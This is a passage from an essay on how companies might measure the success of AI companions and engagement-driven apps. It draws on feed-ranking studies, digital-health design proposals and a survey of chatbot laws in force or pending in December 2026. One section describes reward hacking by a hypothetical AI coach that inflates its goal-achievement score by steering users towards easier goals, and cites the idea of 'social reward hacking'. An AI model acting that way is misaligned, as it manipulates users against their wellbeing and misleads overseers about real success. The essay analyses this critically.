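Regret is also an unreliable guide to whether someone chose well. A third executive in the dialogue observes that people may regret a good choice because they imagine the alternative was better, or fail to regret a bad one because they don't know what they missed. Aspirants are especially at risk of the second mistake because they can't yet fully appreciate what they were hoping to gain.

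Companies already use similar surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop asked users about individual posts or videos. Few people see these surveys, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Meta's version 12 shows what can happen when a company optimises heavily for a weak predictor's output.

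### What happened when researchers ranked posts by preference

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested what a feed would contain if it followed what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts that each person rated highest.

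The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the latest posts did, and more hostility towards political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences produced a happier, less angry and less partisan feed than Twitter's.

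As a side effect, it also showed people fewer posts from the other side, which was the main reason the feed became less partisan. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents, because people had asked only for less of the abuse that annoyed them. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

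The study simulated the new feed using about 20 posts per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's algorithm. Civil posts from opponents may have been too rare in that small pool for anyone to choose them. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it or been better off with it.

Still, the side effect matters for AI companions. A man who wants to be a more patient father might sincerely say that he prefers replies that take his side. A company that tuned its chatbot on his stated preferences could end up with the same flattery as if it had tuned on thumbs-up ratings.

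Some kinds of engagement also reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because they were arguing. X's published code gives predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes.

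The finding about replies is tentative because it rests on only about 65 replies, 6.8 per cent of the 961 actions the researchers analysed. If it holds up, it is awkward for companies that make AI companions, because chatbot users do little except reply.

A companion could also game reflective endorsement more directly than a feed could, by talking people out of their regrets. If Owen said he had wasted his evening, the coach could tell him that he clearly needed the company. A survey sent a week later by someone other than the coach would be harder for the coach to influence, but not impossible.

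### Enough use, and no more

Some researchers in digital health aim for "effective engagement", meaning enough use to achieve the intended result. To measure it, they need to know how much use is enough. The best way to find out is to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, as Bowles and colleagues plan to do with meditation. A company could then count how many users reach that amount and give its staff no credit for use beyond it.

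This would remove much of the incentive to prolong use, and it suits Habito, where a five-second glance could be all someone needed. But for most products nobody knows the right amount of use. Meditation researchers haven't agreed on a minimum, and Sudina and Plonsky found only weak relationships between any kind of practice and progress in Spanish or French.

People also differ in how much use they need. One person may sleep well after five sessions with an app while another needs fifty, so a single threshold could lead the company to keep prompting the first person after she has had enough and to stop encouraging the second too soon. A company that set its own threshold would have an incentive to set it high, and could justify this by pointing to heavy users, who often do well. Effective engagement is therefore more useful as a limit on how much use to encourage than as a measure of success.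 To know whether someone has had enough, the company still has to find out whether she has got what she wanted.

### Features that fade

A company could also try to make its own prompts unnecessary. In *The ABC of digital health*, Grüning, Beermann and colleagues (2026) offer a framework of accessibility, buildability and continuity for turning health research into apps that people keep using. For continuity, they recommend phasing out streaks, points and competition as the behaviour starts to sustain itself. They cite experiments in which rewards weakened people's own motivation, and warn that an app built only on these features may get people to engage with the app instead of the behaviour it is meant to support.

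They also argue that an app can be useful when nobody opens it. Their main example is one sec, which interrupts people with a short breathing pause when they open a distracting app. Someone may not open one sec itself for weeks while it keeps working in the background.

In a language app, fading might mean hiding the streak after three months of steady practice and checking whether the learner carries on. If she does, the app has helped her form a habit. If she stops, the app can restore the streak.

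The framework is a design proposal rather than a trial, and Grüning works with one sec on research. The framework keeps 30-, 60- and 90-day retention among its measures of continuity, alongside direct measures such as reduced screen time. A team with a retention target would have little reason to begin any fading.

Earlier studies give mixed support. People who photographed their meals kept doing so for a week without prompts, but the bank's customers gradually stopped doing what its app had rewarded. A company could also claim to follow the advice and keep deciding that users weren't ready. To prevent this, it could set the date in advance and withdraw the feature from a random half of the users who reach it. Ideally it would also measure what they do outside the app, because a learner who replaces her daily lesson with a weekly conversation with a Spanish neighbour has a better habit than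 before.

### When the goal is still changing

All these measures work best for people who know what they want. A beginner may not know yet, and it can be right for her goal to change. Someone who starts learning Spanish to order lunch in Seville may come to care about reading Borges, and drop restaurant phrases for short stories. Her teacher would have failed if judged by the goal she wrote down on the first day.

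If the goal is updated whenever the user changes her mind, an AI coach can easily succeed by steering users towards goals they already meet, even though updating seems fairer. Suppose a company scores its coach by the share of users who reach their current goal. A hundred shy people sign up wanting two close friends, and after a year 20 of them have succeeded. The coach persuades another 50 that they really need a quiet evening routine, which they already have. The score rises from 20 to 70 per cent without anyone making another friend.

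This is a version of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) say that nudging people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy is also reward hacking. They use the term "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape what someone wants or perceives, and so earns short-term rewards such as longer conversations or better ratings while harming that person's long-term wellbeing. If the coach is rewarded in training when people reach their goals, and soothing talk leads people to lower their goals, the coach will learn to use soothing talk even if nobody intends it.

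But good teachers also change people's goals. A wise friend might rightly tell one of those hundred people that he doesn't need a crowd. An easier goal alone doesn't show whether the coach enlightened him or wore him down.

A company can at least measure how much its coach influences users' goals by randomly assigning people to two versions, recording their goals at the start, and comparing these with what they want six months later. If one version is warmer and its users lower their goals twice as often, the company should have someone read a sample of their conversations before counting those users as successes.

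Another idea from Lyngs and colleagues that suits aspirants is to rely on the judgement of similar people with more experience. Fluent speakers know what fluency is like, so they may be better than beginners at judging which lessons were worth the trouble. Their judgement has its own bias, because people who spent years on something tend to think it worthwhile, and the views of those who sensibly gave up are left out. It would still be harder for an AI coach to influence their judgement than the opinion of the person it talks to every night.

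### The paternalism objection

Many people will dislike the idea of a company deciding what its users ought to want. In Lyngs and colleagues' dialogue, a libertarian executive called Randy argues that if people spend every spare second on cat videos, the company should show them cat videos. He says that nobody else knows what is good for them, that sometimes they just want to indulge themselves, and that it is disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an ideal self that a company has inferred.

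Staff at a company that makes AI companions could easily mistake their own idea of a good life for their users' considered wishes. Warren Teitelman's software drew a similar complaint in the 1960s. It corrected users' errors by guessing what they had meant, and critics said it did what Teitelman would have meant. Someone who talks to a pirate character every evening for fun shouldn't have to justify it as personal growth.

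But tuning on engagement also means choosing between a user's wishes. When a man says he wishes he read more poetry and then watches cat videos, his wishes conflict, and a company that follows his clicks favors the second. The objection is also weaker when the user has asked for help. Replika promises in its listing to nudge people to see their friends, so using a follow-up survey to check whether they do only holds the company to its offer and doesn't override anyone's wishes.

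The hard cases are those in which a user's requests conflict. Suppose a woman asks her coach in the morning not to let her put off a phone call, then asks it that evening to drop the subject. Randy would have it drop the subject. A reasonable compromise is for the coach to remind her once of her morning request and then do as she says, so that she makes the final decision deliberately.

Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment as a way of thinking about such cases. Most work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people want, assumes that a person's goals exist before she meets the system and stay put. Socioaffective alignment drops that assumption and asks how a system should behave when it and its user keep influencing each other. Kirk and colleagues set out three conflicts within one person:

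- whether an AI should satisfy her present wishes or challenge them for her future benefit
- how she can make choices that are her own when the AI helps to shape what she wants
- how to weigh a good AI companion against her need for other people

They would allow a system to encourage change through evidence and sound argument, or to make its help slightly harder to get so that people don't lose their skills. They would allow this sort of persuasion only "if this is sought by the user", which answers much of the paternalism objection.

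They don't offer a score. They acknowledge that autonomy is hard to put into practice, particularly the difference between a legitimate change of preference and undue influence. A company would need to measure that difference in the case of the shy users. Their proposal to let users see how a system is influencing them would help. A user who learned that the coach had raised the subject of quiet evenings 40 times might reconsider whether the new goal was hers.

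### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on suicide, deception and children. Little of what they have passed affects how companies measure success.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it does | Effect on engagement targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Requires disclosure, a suicide protocol and protections for minors | None, though minors get break reminders |
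| New York, Article 47 | In force | Requires crisis referrals and notices that the chatbot isn't human | None |
| New York, Article 48 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Bans certain features for minors | Restricts flattery and some engagement tuning |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders sent in September 2025 | Requires companies to answer questions | Asks how they make money from engagement |
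| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Nothing yet | Could restrict addictive design |

California's law had the ambitious aim of addressing the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots, according to a legislative analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). But it mainly requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to take extra steps for users known to be minors. Companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and people injured by a breach can sue, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A company could meet all these duties and still pay its staff bonuses for longer conversations. A bill to amend the law had reached the Assembly's appropriations committee by July 2026,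 according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

New York's Article 47 is similar. It requires companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day (Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026). A company would have to show only one notice a night to someone who chats for two and a half hours every night.

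These notices may help people who are confused, but they are unlikely to weaken an attachment. Kirk and colleagues cite the example of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Article 48 goes further, but only for minors. The amended bill for it, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, not only companions, and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It prohibits "flattery or sycophancy", which training on user approval can produce. It also prohibits replies that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. This is the only provision in these state laws that mentions engagement as something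 companies optimise, but a company could still train its chatbot to keep teenagers talking, as long as the guardrails held and it avoided the other banned features.

The bill could also hinder better measures. It bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make it harder for a companion to exploit a teenager's secrets, but it would also stop a coaching chatbot from asking her on Thursday whether she had spoken up in class, as she said on Monday she would. The company could probably still ask her in a separate questionnaire.

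In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from user engagement and how they test for harm to children. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) links the inquiry to growing public concern about chatbots. The orders set no rules, but the answers could show regulators whether the companies measure anything besides use.

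The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could regulate product design directly. The Commission consulted in 2025 on consumer problems including manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

Much would depend on how the law defined addictive design. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the effect of a feature depends on the content around it. In their model, autoplay does more harm with gossip than with science lessons. A ban on streaks would likewise remove them from effective and ineffective courses alike. A rule requiring companies to test what a feature does for users would avoid that problem, but regulators would first have to decide which results count.
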